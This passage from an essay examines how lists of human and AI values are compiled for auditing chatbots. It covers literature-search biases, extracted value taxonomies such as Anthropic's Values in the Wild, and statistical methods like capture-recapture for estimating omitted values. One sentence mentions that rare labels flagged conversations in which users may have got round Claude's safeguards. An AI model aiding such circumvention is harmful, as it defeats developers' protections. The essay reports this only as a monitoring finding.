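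Smart and colleagues recognize part of this. They write that the utility result is "not surprising" because utility maximization is inherent in learning from human feedback, but they don't connect the result to their choice of seeds. In their limitations section, they say that the sample is small and that they don't claim completeness, but they don't discuss whether other seeds would have given different results.

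A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 90% of papers on learning from feedback use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 30% of other alignment papers do. If feedback papers made up 87% of the sample, the overall result would be 82%, which matches the real result. If they made up only half of the whole field, the field's true figure would be 60%, and if they made up a third, it would be 50%. On these assumptions, "most alignment papers substitute preferences for values" could still be true, but 82% would be much too high for the field.

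The findings that 79% of papers don't define values and 91% don't say whose values they mean depend less on the seed papers, since a paper about human feedback can still do both. In one seed paper, an exception to the second finding, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

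Companies trained widely used chatbots through learning from human feedback, so how this branch of research treats values has practical consequences. This is another possible defense of the seeds, and I find it a convincing reason to study these papers. But it supports a conclusion about the branch, while Smart and colleagues draw one about the whole field.

### A search by query

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, with published queries. The main query looked for "value alignment", "alignment problem", "value-based reasoning" or "human preference", together with a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "agent". It returned 535 papers, of which 90 passed screening. A second query, for virtue ethics and the social contract, added 31, and a third, for systems of several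 interacting agents, added eight. Bibliographies added 44 more, and the review covered 172 papers after a small correction to the total. One researcher analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and the full text of 85.

| | Four seeds | Scopus queries |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2016–2024 | Up to November 2023 |
| To be included, a paper had to | Treat value alignment as more than a passing term | Explain value alignment to some extent and discuss its challenges |
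| Papers read in full | 94 | 85 |
| Usual idea of a value | Undefined, with preferences as a stand-in | Based on Schwartz |

McKinlay and colleagues report that most of the 172 papers they reviewed took their understanding of values from Schwartz, while a minority used Rokeach or moral foundations theory. In the other review, which covered 94 papers, Schwartz appears only as a theory that some papers mention. Depending on which review they read, someone who read only one would think that alignment researchers had largely settled on one theory of values or that they had hardly any.

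Much of this difference probably comes from how the papers were selected. A query for "value-based reasoning" finds papers by researchers who build explicit lists of values into software, and they need a list to start from. McKinlay and colleagues also required each paper to explain value alignment, if only indirectly through a proposed method, which would have removed some papers with vague terms. The Scopus search ended in 2023 and left out most workshops and many computer science conferences, where much of the research on language models appears.

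The two reviews agree on one important point. McKinlay and colleagues found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. In the review's account, a value is general and abstract, a goal is what the value leads someone to pursue in a particular situation, and a preference is a ranking of the available options. Someone who values health might have the goal of walking more and prefer a flat near a park. An AI system that learns only the preference can't determine whether the person likes walking, trees or quiet streets.

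This agreement comes from a largely different set of papers, so it supports the criticism that the field confuses preferences with values. The support is only partial because the main query included "human preference" and the review cites at least two of the four seeds.

The Scopus review's search terms also shaped some of its results. The review concludes that ethical discussion in the field centres on three Western theories: consequentialism, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and virtue ethics. One query included virtue ethics as a search term and supplied about a quarter of the papers found by searching. The researchers reasonably added this query because the topic had come up in their first results, but they had no query for Confucian or Buddhist ethics. They acknowledge that their review gives a mainly Western perspective and covers only papers in English.

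The review also excluded papers about a single value, such as fairness, from the full reading. That makes sense for studying alignment in general, but it makes the 85 papers a poor source for a value list, since the rule would exclude, for example, a paper on filial piety in robots that care for elderly people.

### Different words find different values

The search terms "AI ethics", "value alignment" and "human value" lead to different literatures. Searches for AI ethics guidelines return demands on the people who build and run AI, such as transparency and accountability. Searches for value alignment return methods for teaching a machine what people want. The Value Imprint query, "human value", returned work by philosophers on justice and well-being.

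Truthfulness was among the least mentioned of the 17 principles that Corrêa and colleagues found in AI ethics guidelines, but many of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed aimed for AI that is "helpful, honest and harmless", a standard from Anthropic. Timing may explain part of the difference, since nearly two thirds of the guidelines came out between 2017 and 2019, before chatbots that could invent convincing falsehoods were in wide use. A compiler who searched only for guidelines could easily leave honesty off a list meant for chatbots.

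The choice of literature would also change how an auditor labels the chatbot's advice to stay near a frail father. Among the eleven principles from the guidelines, the closest label is probably beneficence. The guidelines mostly used solidarity for jobs and social safety nets, so it fits less well, although the word sounds closer. An auditor who followed the papers on human feedback would record only whether people preferred the reply, and one who followed the Scopus papers would probably use Schwartz's values and choose conformity.

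Scoring all 576 papers in the snowball wouldn't have helped Smart and colleagues much, because papers that cite none of the four seeds would still be outside the sampling frame. One of the papers that McKinlay and colleagues drew on most for the challenges of alignment is Trevor Bench-Capon's 2020 comparison of ethical theories as a basis for autonomous systems, which came out too early to cite any seed but the oldest. Starting a second snowball from papers like his, and scoring the results on the same rubric, would show how much of the 82% reflects the field and how much reflects the choice of seeds.

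## Pooled questionnaires and value lists extracted from text

If every search turns up a different set of values, an auditor could use either of two approaches that researchers have tried. One is to merge many existing lists in the hope that each fills the others' gaps. The other is to skip the literature and collect values from what people and chatbots write.

### Merging 44 questionnaires

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) built *ValueBench* by merging 44 psychological questionnaires and value lists, with 453 value dimensions in total. The next largest collection in their comparison had 13 questionnaires and 69 traits. They rewrote the questionnaire items as requests for advice, such as "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?", and put them to six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2. GPT-4 Turbo then rated how far each answer leaned towards yes. The pool of values is now more interesting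 than the scores, because those models are long out of date.

The table of sources has 46 rows and 586 dimensions in total. The figure of 453 may be what remained after the researchers removed duplicates, since several questionnaires overlap. About 42% of the 586 dimensions come from questionnaires that Ren and colleagues classify purely as personality tests, including scales for anxiety, stress and personality disorders. They acknowledge that a few dimensions describe states more than values.

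Ren and colleagues don't list where each questionnaire was developed, but their references give a rough idea. Rokeach's list and two of Schwartz's questionnaires supply 138 of the 586 dimensions (24%), and Schwartz took many of his values from Rokeach. Four lists about managers and business supply another 97 (17%), 49 of them from a 1967 article on American managers. Two scales from Chinese journals and one about social face supply five dimensions in total. Some others, such as the Social Axioms Survey and the MFQ-2, had international origins. But the pool includes neither the Chinese Value Survey nor the Iranian scale for *qeirat*.

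Pooling did help with some values. Face has no category among Schwartz's ten values, but the pool includes it, and the six models differed noticeably in how much they encouraged concern for it. The pool also includes long-term orientation, which Hofstede took from the Chinese Value Survey.

How much a larger pool helps depends on whether its sources are independent. Suppose each questionnaire has a 10% chance of including a certain value. If the chances were independent, all 44 would miss it only about 1% of the time. But suppose there is also a probability $q$ that the value is missing from the literature that all the questionnaires draw on. Then

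$$P(\text{missing from the pool}) = q + (1-q)\times 0.9^{44}$$

If $q$ is 0.3, the pool omits the value 31% of the time, and adding another 44 questionnaires from the same literature lowers this only to 30%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their pool may have inherited regional and cultural biases from its sources.

Adding languages to a dataset doesn't necessarily add values to the list. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) notes that most theories and datasets about values are in English and Western-oriented. Its researchers collected 10,000 passages each in Arabic, Chinese and Korean, but sorted them under Schwartz's 19 values. They had to build a separate list to cover Buddhist ideas such as non-attachment and impermanence.

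### Values from 308,210 conversations

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a list without starting from any questionnaire. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, all from one week in February. They processed the sample in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgment each request needed. A question about the capital of France needs none, and one about whether to change careers needs a lot. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the upper half of the scale.
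2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read these and named the values that the AI's messages expressed, in one to four words each. It had no list to choose from.
3. To protect privacy, the software discarded any label that came from only one or a few conversations. This left 3,307 different AI values.
4. An algorithm grouped labels with similar meanings, a model named the groups, and the researchers edited the names and descriptions.

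The finished taxonomy has four levels, with 3,307, 266, 26 and 5 entries. The researchers chose the number of levels and the five categories at the top. The algorithm then aimed to shrink the list by the same proportion each time:

$$\left(\frac{5}{3307}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.115$$

That would give about 380 and 44 entries at the middle levels. The actual counts were lower, probably because duplicates were merged. The five categories are therefore a convenient summary, not evidence that AI systems have five kinds of values.

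| Category | What it covers | Share of all value mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Efficiency, quality, use of resources | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Logical consistency, rigour, learning | 22.2% |
| Social | Relationships, community, respect | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, security, preventing harm | 13.9% |
| Personal | Authenticity, autonomy, growth | 11.1% |

The full list includes filial piety. The method's clearest advantage over a fixed list is that labellers can write any phrase, so they don't have to label the chatbot's advice to stay near a frail father as either duty or kindness. But filial piety is one of many rare labels, and an auditor who reports only the five categories would lose it again.

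Huang and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists and found an apparent equivalent for every value on both. Some matches are loose. For example, they match Schwartz's stimulation, which is about excitement and novelty, partly to "playfulness and humor". With 3,307 labels available, most values would probably have some match. Claude's training data also presumably included a good deal about Schwartz and Rokeach, so some of its labels may have come from the literature that the method was meant to replace.

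### What the sample and the labeller leave out

The sample came from one company's customers in one week, so it left out people who used other companies' chatbots or none. It also left out requests with factual answers, which probably made epistemic values look less common than they are in Claude's work as a whole, since accuracy matters most when an answer can be wrong.

The privacy rule is reasonable, but it can remove values that have no settled English name. Suppose 20 conversations express *qeirat*. The value would probably stay in the list if Claude gave all of them the same label, but if it wrote "family honour" for two, "protectiveness" for another two and so on, every label might be too rare to keep. The labels were all in English even though some of the conversations were not, and Huang and colleagues warn that this could underrepresent some cultures.

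Using Claude to label its own replies creates further problems. The researchers note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which its training emphasized, though it may also understand the reasons behind its replies better than another labeller. Helpfulness was the most common value, found in 23.4% of the conversations. Human reviewers had trouble telling ordinary helpfulness from unusual helpfulness, and the researchers counted both.

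Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations and approved them in 79 (98.8%). This is limited evidence that the labels were accurate, because the reviewers judged whether Claude's labels were reasonable instead of producing their own for comparison, and the researchers did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. Users had also submitted the 80 conversations as feedback, so the conversations may not have been typical.

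The wording of the instructions also affects how often values are found. When Huang and colleagues told Claude to record only values that users directly stated, it found at least one in 45% of the conversations. When they asked how the AI had responded to values that users expressed or strongly implied, Claude found such values in 64%. Both results came from the same kind of model and the same sample, so the change of instructions added 19 percentage points.

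Some labels describe the task more than the AI's own priorities. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the labeller may record religious devotion as a value. The researchers note that this value guides the text, but that it is unclear whether the AI can be said to hold it.

A labeller's cultural leanings could affect the results too. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries. This doesn't prove that Claude labels other values badly, since a model can recognize values it doesn't favour. Testing that would require a set of conversations in many languages, already labelled by local readers. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) uses a similar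 design for the simpler task of judging whether an answer is appropriate, and scores models' accuracy separately in each of 14 languages.

### From an open list to a closed one

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a follow-up that reused the 2025 list. Researchers merged the list's 3,307 values by hand into 339, then sampled 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

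The sample is much better balanced by language than ordinary traffic would be, but the value list was fixed and came from the earlier conversations. If Claude expressed a value in Indonesian that was not on the 2025 list, the labeller had no label for it. An extracted list is open to new values only while researchers are first building it, and anyone who reuses it is working with a closed list.

The researchers looked for values that tended to appear together and summarized them on four axes, such as warmth versus rigour. The axes accounted for 15% of the variation between conversations. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

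A labeller's errors could produce part of this pattern. If a fraction $t$ of replies really are warm, and the labeller detects warmth in a fraction $s$ of those and wrongly reports it in a fraction $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{observed share} = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

Say $s$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.15. A model that is warm in 10% of its replies would score 22.5%, and one that is warm in 20% would score 30%. Both scores are too high, but the comparison between the models points the right way. Now suppose Claude is equally warm in English and Hindi, at 20%, but the labeller mistakes ordinary Hindi courtesies for warmth, which raises $f$ to 0.25. Hindi would score 38% and English 30%, a difference that comes entirely from the labeller. (These error rates are invented.)

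According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labeller was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Anthropic checked its labels for language bias on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out that some bias remained. Translation is a good way to test whether language alone changes the labels, but a translated English reply may lack the courtesies Claude would use when writing in Hindi, and these are the most likely source of confusion.

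### Two lists with the same labeller

Two other extracted lists, one from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* and one from Ye and colleagues, rely on Kaleido, a language model that names the values relevant to a piece of text. Its developers trained it largely on examples that GPT-4 wrote.

| | Values in the Wild | The Pluralistic Moral Gap | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Claude's replies to users | Reddit comments and models' judgments | Models' answers from four earlier projects |
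| Model that named the values | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kaleido | Kaleido |
| Broadest level of the list | 5 categories | 60 clusters | 5 factors |

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used Reddit posts instead of the literature. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask commenters whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then prompted it three times to judge whether the new version came from that forum. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never identified as forum posts, because a model might otherwise repeat comments from its training data. This was a sensible precaution, but it favoured conflicts that were unusual for the forum. The commenters are also unlikely to represent people in general, since they are English speakers who choose to judge strangers' disputes.

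Kaleido found 3,783 value expressions in the comments and the models' explanations. An algorithm sorted these into 73 clusters, and five annotators reduced them to 60. Four of the five proposed the same final list, but the clusters overlapped heavily. Their silhouette score was only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean better-separated groups, so another method could have grouped the expressions quite differently.

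The study's main finding about values is that the models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people. Kaleido may have exaggerated the difference, because Reddit comments are often sarcastic or vague, and mislabeling them would spread the labels across more values. But if people were really as concentrated as the models, and the wrong labels fell evenly on all 60 values, Kaleido would have to mislabel about 71% of the human mentions to produce the 35.2% figure. That seems far too many, so random errors probably explain only part of the gap.

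Ye and colleagues' version of the lexical method uses text written by models instead of a dictionary. It still depends partly on the psychology literature, because one of its four sources was ValueBench, which takes its questions from 44 psychological questionnaires. Models answered these questions, and Kaleido then extracted values from the answers. A value that none of the questionnaires covered was therefore less likely to come up.

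When two labels had similar meanings, Ye and colleagues kept the more frequent one. This prevents duplicates but favours broad, familiar names, so "filial piety" could be replaced by "respect". One of their five factors, risk-taking, combines challenge, boldness, adventure, change and thrill-seeking, and closely resembles Schwartz's stimulation. Models may organize these values as people do, or the prompts, which came from research using Schwartz's questionnaire, may have made the scores for these values rise and fall together.

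### More about reasoning, less about private life

The extracted lists contain values that the older ones mostly lack. Huang and colleagues found that few of the human value lists they examined included epistemic or analytical values such as logical coherence and strategic thinking. Rokeach's list had "logical" and "intellectual", but these are only a couple of its 36 entries, whereas 22% of the value mentions in Claude's replies were epistemic. Including these values is an improvement for auditing a system that people use for analysis and writing, because a chatbot that reasons carelessly can do harm that a score for benevolence or tradition would not reveal.

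However, people tell a chatbot only some of what they care about. Huang and colleagues also extracted 2,483 values from the users' side of the conversations, counting only those that users stated directly. The ten most common were authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, directness, thoroughness, clear communication, accuracy, simplicity and precision. None concerns family, faith or loyalty. Even authenticity, the most personal of the ten, came up most often when people were creating marketing content, writing fiction or preparing materials to advance their careers.

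This list looks very different from what people say in surveys, where benevolence usually ranks near the top, but people's values need not have changed. Suppose that 90% of users value clarity, that it is relevant to half of all conversations, and that users mention it in 5% of those. It would appear in 2.25% of conversations. Now suppose that 60% of users believe in caring for their parents, that one conversation in 200 is about parents, and that users state the belief in a tenth of those. It would appear in 0.03%. Clarity would look 75 times as common, although only one and a half times as many people hold it. (The inputs are invented, though the real figure for clarity was 2.2%.)

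People who think a machine should have no part in religious or family decisions won't ask one about those decisions, so the values they hold most firmly could be the least visible in conversations with AI. A larger sample of conversations wouldn't help.

### When it is enough to describe the model

Huang and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to describe an AI system, not humanity. They call their entries "AI values" and define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. On this view, what users keep to themselves is outside the study's scope. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that Schwartz's system may not suit language models because psychologists designed and tested it for people. They report that their own factors are better than his at predicting which models are safer. However, they drew some of their text from BeaverTails, a dataset made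 for research on harmful answers, which may have given their list an advantage on that test.

This defence works well when developers want to monitor a system or compare two versions of it. Huang and colleagues found a few rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", which led them to conversations where users might have got round Claude's safeguards. An auditor working from a list of admirable human values might never have looked for these labels.

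A value list extracted from Claude's replies works less well for other companies' models. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that when values conflicted, Claude models consistently gave more priority to "ethical responsibility" and to intellectual integrity than other models did. The list may therefore have fine distinctions where Claude has a lot to say and gaps where another model would say more.

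The defence fails when an auditor claims that a model neglects something people care about, because a list made from Claude's replies can't contain a value that Claude never expressed. Comparing the list with the values that users stated would catch some of these omissions, but the two lists are not equivalent because Huang and colleagues applied a stricter rule to users, counting only values they stated directly.

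*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* does better because it drew its value list from people's explanations as well as models', so the list could include values that the commenters raised and the models ignored. The paper could therefore report that inclusivity was 41% more common in the people's explanations than in the models'. However, the commenters are still a narrow group.

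## Finding the values that a literature search missed

Medical researchers face a similar problem, because a review of whether a treatment works can go wrong if it overlooks some of the trials. They have developed ways to plan a search, test it and estimate what it missed, and compilers of value lists could borrow most of these methods. But a medical reviewer usually wants an average, which one more similar trial barely changes, while a compiler wants each value to appear at least once. Overlooking a single paper can therefore matter a lot to a compiler if no other paper covers the same value.

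### Planning and reporting the search

The easiest step is to write down the sampling frame before searching, including the languages, fields, dates and kinds of publication the search will cover and the reasons for leaving out the rest. The compiler should also write down whose values the list is meant to cover. If the list is meant to cover everyone's values but the frame is nine English-language journals, as it was for Value Imprint, the compiler can either widen the search or give the list a narrower name. Doing this in advance helps because someone who has already seen the results can easily find a reason to stop searching once the list looks right.

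*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) provides a 16-item checklist for reporting a search. Reviewers who follow it name each database, copy out every query exactly as they ran it, justify any limits on language or date, and give the number of records from each source. Another team could then repeat the search with one change, such as adding a Korean database, and see which values that adds. The checklist covers only reporting, so a compiler who searched a single journal could still comply with it fully. Repeating a search can also be difficult in practice. *PRISMA-S* cites research in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian co-author had reproducible searches.

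### Testing the query

A compiler can test a query on works already known to be relevant. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, recommend collecting these benchmark works before writing the query, from sources such as earlier reviews and experts' suggestions. The compiler then runs the query and calculates

$$\text{relative recall} = \frac{\text{benchmark works that the query finds}}{\text{benchmark works in the database}}$$

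If the query misses a work, the compiler reads the work's title and abstract to find words the query lacked. Benchmark works that aren't in the database don't count against the query, but they show that the compiler also needs other sources.

Suppose a compiler collects a benchmark of 40 works on values, 30 of which are in the database. The query "human value" finds 18 of the 30, a recall of 60%. It finds 17 of the 20 philosophy papers but only one of the 10 from nursing and anthropology. If the benchmark had contained only philosophy, recall would have been 85% and the query would have seemed adequate. A compiler should therefore report recall separately for each field and language. The figures will be rough, since even 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true recall of about 42% to 75%.

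Few reviewers report such a test. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from many fields and 100 review plans from Cochrane, a medical organization known for its rigour. Only one review and one plan mentioned testing the search query. Lagisz and colleagues also warn that nobody has an objective way to check whether a benchmark set is representative.

### What other languages add

A search with no language limit can still return almost only English records if its search terms are in English. *Applications, ethics, and future agenda of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)*, a 2026 review of research on tourism and hospitality, used English search terms, and 1,492 of the 1,500 records it retrieved from one large database were in English. To find work in other languages, a compiler needs queries written by speakers of those languages and regional databases such as SciELO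 for Spanish and Portuguese, J-STAGE for Japanese and CNKI for Chinese.

Conservation scientists have measured how many studies a search of non-English journals can add. In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) looked for studies that tested ways of protecting wildlife and habitats. Native speakers of 16 languages listed the relevant journals, and 38 searchers checked the titles and abstracts of 419,679 papers without using a search query. They found 1,234 eligible studies, compared with 4,412 in an English-language database that used the same criteria.

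When a search adds studies to a value list, the number of subjects that only those studies cover matters more than the number of studies. Amano and colleagues divided the world into squares measuring two degrees on each side. English-language studies covered 952 squares, and studies in other languages added 238, a gain of 25%. They also added 5% more amphibian species, 9% more mammals and 32% more birds. Studies in ten of the languages tended to have weaker designs than those in English, but this matters less for compiling a value list, because even a badly controlled study of filial piety is evidence that people care about it.

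Researchers have found less benefit from searching non-English literature in medicine. Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, re-examined 70 reports on medical treatments and tests. Excluding non-English publications would have changed the conclusions of only four. They also cite a review in which this exclusion changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses.

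This is good evidence against translating everything for a typical medical review, but it doesn't apply well to value lists. In three of the four affected reports, a non-English publication was the only one available on some outcome. Hausner and colleagues accept that a wider search can be worthwhile when a treatment is available only in certain countries, and a value named in only one language is probably more like such a treatment. *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* notes that leaving out other languages consistently affected results in complementary and alternative medicine, while the evidence for medicine in general is mixed.

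Regional literature also has gaps. Vu, Rigg and colleagues (2025), in *What Difference Does Language Make?*, separately reviewed English and Vietnamese research on climate change and the health of outdoor workers in Asian cities. They found 18 relevant studies in English and only eight in Vietnamese, but the eight covered a broader range of illnesses and weather. However, the Vietnamese studies had little on gender or migration, and only one explicitly covered informal workers, who make up over two thirds of Vietnam's workforce. Vu and colleagues add that self-censorship is common in Vietnam and that writers avoid openly criticizing the government. A list of Vietnamese values compiled from these databases might therefore include much more about duty than about dissent.

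### Sources that journals leave out

Journals in any language leave out much of what people value. Researchers have already built lists from dictionaries and interviews, and compilers could add theses, sermons, proverbs, advice columns and records of customary law. These sources have their own biases, but they are unlikely to share those of philosophy journals. Sermons probably overrepresent piety, for example, and advice columns probably overrepresent family quarrels.

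Another source of missed values is the items and words that questionnaire designers discarded. The MFQ-2 team and the Estonian researchers both dropped most of the ones they started with. Some were probably just badly worded. Others may have failed because they described a value that takes different forms in different countries, and someone compiling a value list would want to know about those. Asking the designers for their discarded items would also reduce publication bias.

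### Estimating how many values are missing

Capture-recapture, a method first used to count fish, gives a rough estimate of what a search has missed. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If few fish in the second batch are marked, most of the fish in the lake have probably never been caught.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the same reasoning to two searches for the same things. Suppose there are $N$ values in all, list A has $N_A$ of them, list B has $N_B$, and $N_{AB}$ are on both. If the lists are independent, A should contain about the same share of B's values as of all values:

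$$\frac{N_{AB}}{N_B} \approx \frac{N_A}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{N_A N_B}{N_{AB}}$$

Say list A has 56 values, list B has 40, and 20 are on both. A contains half of B's values, so it probably contains about half of all values, which makes the total 56 × 40 / 20 = 112. Together the lists have 56 + 40 − 20 = 76 different values, so about 36 are missing. A more exact formula from Webster and Kemp gives 39 missing values, with a standard deviation of 15. Even if the lists are independent, the true number missing could easily be 25 or 55.

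Value lists are rarely independent, because compilers read one another's work. Borrowing makes the lists overlap more, which makes the estimate of the total too low. Suppose there are 160 values, and list A has 56 of them and list B has 40. Independent lists of these sizes would share about 14 values. If B's compilers borrowed from A and this raised the overlap to 20, the formula would give 56 × 40 / 20 = 112 values, with 36 missing from both lists, when 84 are actually missing.

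The Schwartz Value Survey shows the problem. It has 56 values and repeats about 24 of Rokeach's 36. Because this overlap comes mostly from borrowing, the formula probably underestimates how many values both lists miss. It gives a total of 84 values, of which the two lists contain 68, leaving only 16 missing from both.

The method also assumes that every value is equally easy to find. Suppose 100 values appear in English-language writing and 60 appear only in other languages. Two compilers who search in English each find 80 of the 100, and 64 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 100 with four missing, but 64 are actually missing, because the 60 values in other languages are missing too. Webster and Kemp say the method fails most dramatically in cases like this, although they still think a lower bound is better than no estimate.

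Choosing two unrelated lists, such as one from Persian interviews and one from a Northern Sotho dictionary, would reduce the effect of borrowing. But if one list tends to include what the other leaves out, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high. Someone must also decide which entries match. "Filial piety" and "honoring parents and elders" might count as one value or two. In the example with 56 and 40 values, a strict judge who found 14 matches would estimate a total of 160 values, and a generous one who found 28 would estimate 80. Reviewers who count papers don't have this problem, because they can usually tell whether two records are the same paper.

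### How the estimates have performed

Reviewers have mostly tried capture-recapture on medical papers. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) compared a database search for clinical trials in one diabetes journal with a hand search of the same journal. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to a review on osteoporosis. *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles available* (Lane, Dykeman and colleagues, 2013) applied it to a review on hospital ward rounds, and *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013) applied it to a review on trauma care.

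| Search | Papers found | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues, one journal | 158 | 160 | 158–164 |
| Kastner and colleagues, four databases | 1,246 | 1,838 | Not in the abstract |
| Lane and colleagues, four databases | 38 | 48 | 39–131 |
| Stelfox and colleagues, two databases | 174 | 186 | 180–194 |
| Stelfox and colleagues, three databases | 186 | 236 | 211–284 |

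(The rows cover different stages of screening, so their totals aren't comparable.)

The trauma review is the most informative for value lists. After searching two general medical databases, Stelfox and colleagues estimated that they had missed 12 papers. They then searched a database for nursing and related professions and found exactly 12 new papers, but their revised estimate was that another 50 were still missing. Searching a different field had revealed how much the first two databases had in common. For the smaller set of papers included in the review, the estimated total rose only from 42 to 43.

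When there are more than two sources, the estimate also depends on the choice of statistical model. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011) compares two ways of choosing a model, which gave estimates of 82 and 127 missing papers for one review and 140 and 188 for another. None of these studies had a known total to check its estimates against, so they show that the method is practical but not that it is accurate.

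### When new sources stop adding values

Interviewers often stop when further interviews add nothing new, a point known as saturation. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, one team that analysed 60 interviews with fairly similar people had found all its themes by the twelfth. Another team, working across several cultures, needed 20 to 40. Someone compiling a value list could apply the same rule to papers and stop when, say, three in a row add no new values.

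That rule can easily end a search too early. Suppose that ten values are still missing and each appears in 2% of the remaining papers, independently of the others. The chance that the next three papers contain none of them is

$$0.98^{10 \times 3} \approx 0.55$$

More than half the time, the compiler would stop at once with all ten values still missing. Requiring a longer run of papers before stopping would help find rare values, but not values that never appear in the sampling frame. Someone who reads only English-language philosophy could read 1,000 papers without finding a new value and still miss *qeirat*.

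*From suicidal ideation to hope*, a focus-group study for a therapy programme in Ghana, is a good example of a limited saturation claim. The paper reports saturation after three groups with 19 participants, but only for the recurring patterns it found, and says it does not cover every theme. Someone compiling a value list could similarly claim saturation for "philosophy in English" and then start again in another field or language.

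### Who should screen and group the values

At least two people should screen the papers independently. Webster and Kemp describe a review in which one screener found 177 relevant papers among about 8,000 and the other found 265, with 171 in common. Together they found 271 and missed an estimated four. The first screener alone would have missed a third of the relevant papers. The estimate of four doesn't include relevant papers that the original search left out.

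Screeners also need to know the languages and traditions of the papers they read. Amano and colleagues had to drop Swedish and Dutch because they couldn't find native speakers willing to help. Machine translation has improved a great deal since they advised caution with it in 2021, but even a fluent translation can mislead. If software translated *qeirat* as "jealousy", a screener might reject a paper on it because it seemed to be about an emotion.

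Native speakers won't solve the problem of missed values if they have to apply somebody else's definition of a value. Amano and colleagues trained their searchers with English-language examples and tested them on 51 English-language papers. This was sensible for conservation, where people can agree on whether a study tested a way of protecting birds. For values, it would be better if screeners from several traditions helped write the criteria before screening began. They should also help group the values, since someone who grew up with filial piety is more likely to object to merging it with obedience.

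Panels can also lose the values they were meant to add, depending on how they vote. Rethlefsen and colleagues asked experts to rate 123 possible items for their checklist. An item normally needed a high rating from at least 70% of the experts to pass the first round. At a later meeting, experts restored three items that the earlier rounds had excluded. Suppose a panel of 20 used the 70% rule for values, and four members came from a tradition with a value that the others didn't know. If only those four rated it highly, it would have 20% support and be excluded. A panel could instead keep any value that two members from the same tradition propose, and use majority votes only for matters such as wording.

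A panel of academics may also be poor at noticing what other academics have missed. For *Modular literature review*, reviewers asked an international panel which works their search had overlooked, and every study the panel suggested was already included. Additional searches found four records that the review would probably have missed. Experts from ten countries who read the same journals may overlook the same things, and a professor in Accra can't speak for everyone in Ghana. Interviews with people outside universities would help more in finding the values that academics overlook.

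### Is a longer list worth the trouble?

In the search by Amano and colleagues, only about one paper in 340 was eligible. If each paper took a minute to check, the screening alone would have taken about 7,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Few auditors have that much time, but someone compiling a value list needs only one good source per value and can stop reading about justice after the first few papers. When time is limited, reading 100 papers in a language that nobody has searched is probably more useful than reading another 100 from the same journals.

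A more serious objection is that a long list is harder to apply. Two labellers can agree more easily on seven categories than on 300 values, some of which are nearly synonyms. Agreement matters, but it can't be the only goal, since a list with a single entry would produce perfect agreement. One compromise is to give labellers the long list and group its entries under broader headings. If one labeller chooses filial piety and another chooses respect for elders, they still agree on the heading. The auditor can then report results for individual values only where labellers agree often enough.

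Software makes it easy to check every reply for hundreds of values, but its labels for rare values are often wrong. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 replies express filial piety. A model that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies would flag 90 correctly and 999 by mistake, so only 8% of its labels would be right. The more rare values a list contains, the more often this will happen. An auditor could have someone read the 1,089 flagged replies, which is much less work than reading all 100,000, but this wouldn't recover the ten that the model missed.

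## Checking whether an audit's verdict depends on its list

Even a careful compiler will miss some values, and many auditors will keep using lists that other people made. An auditor can still test how much a conclusion depends on the list by scoring the same answers with several lists and checking whether the conclusion changes.

### Scoring the same answers with several lists

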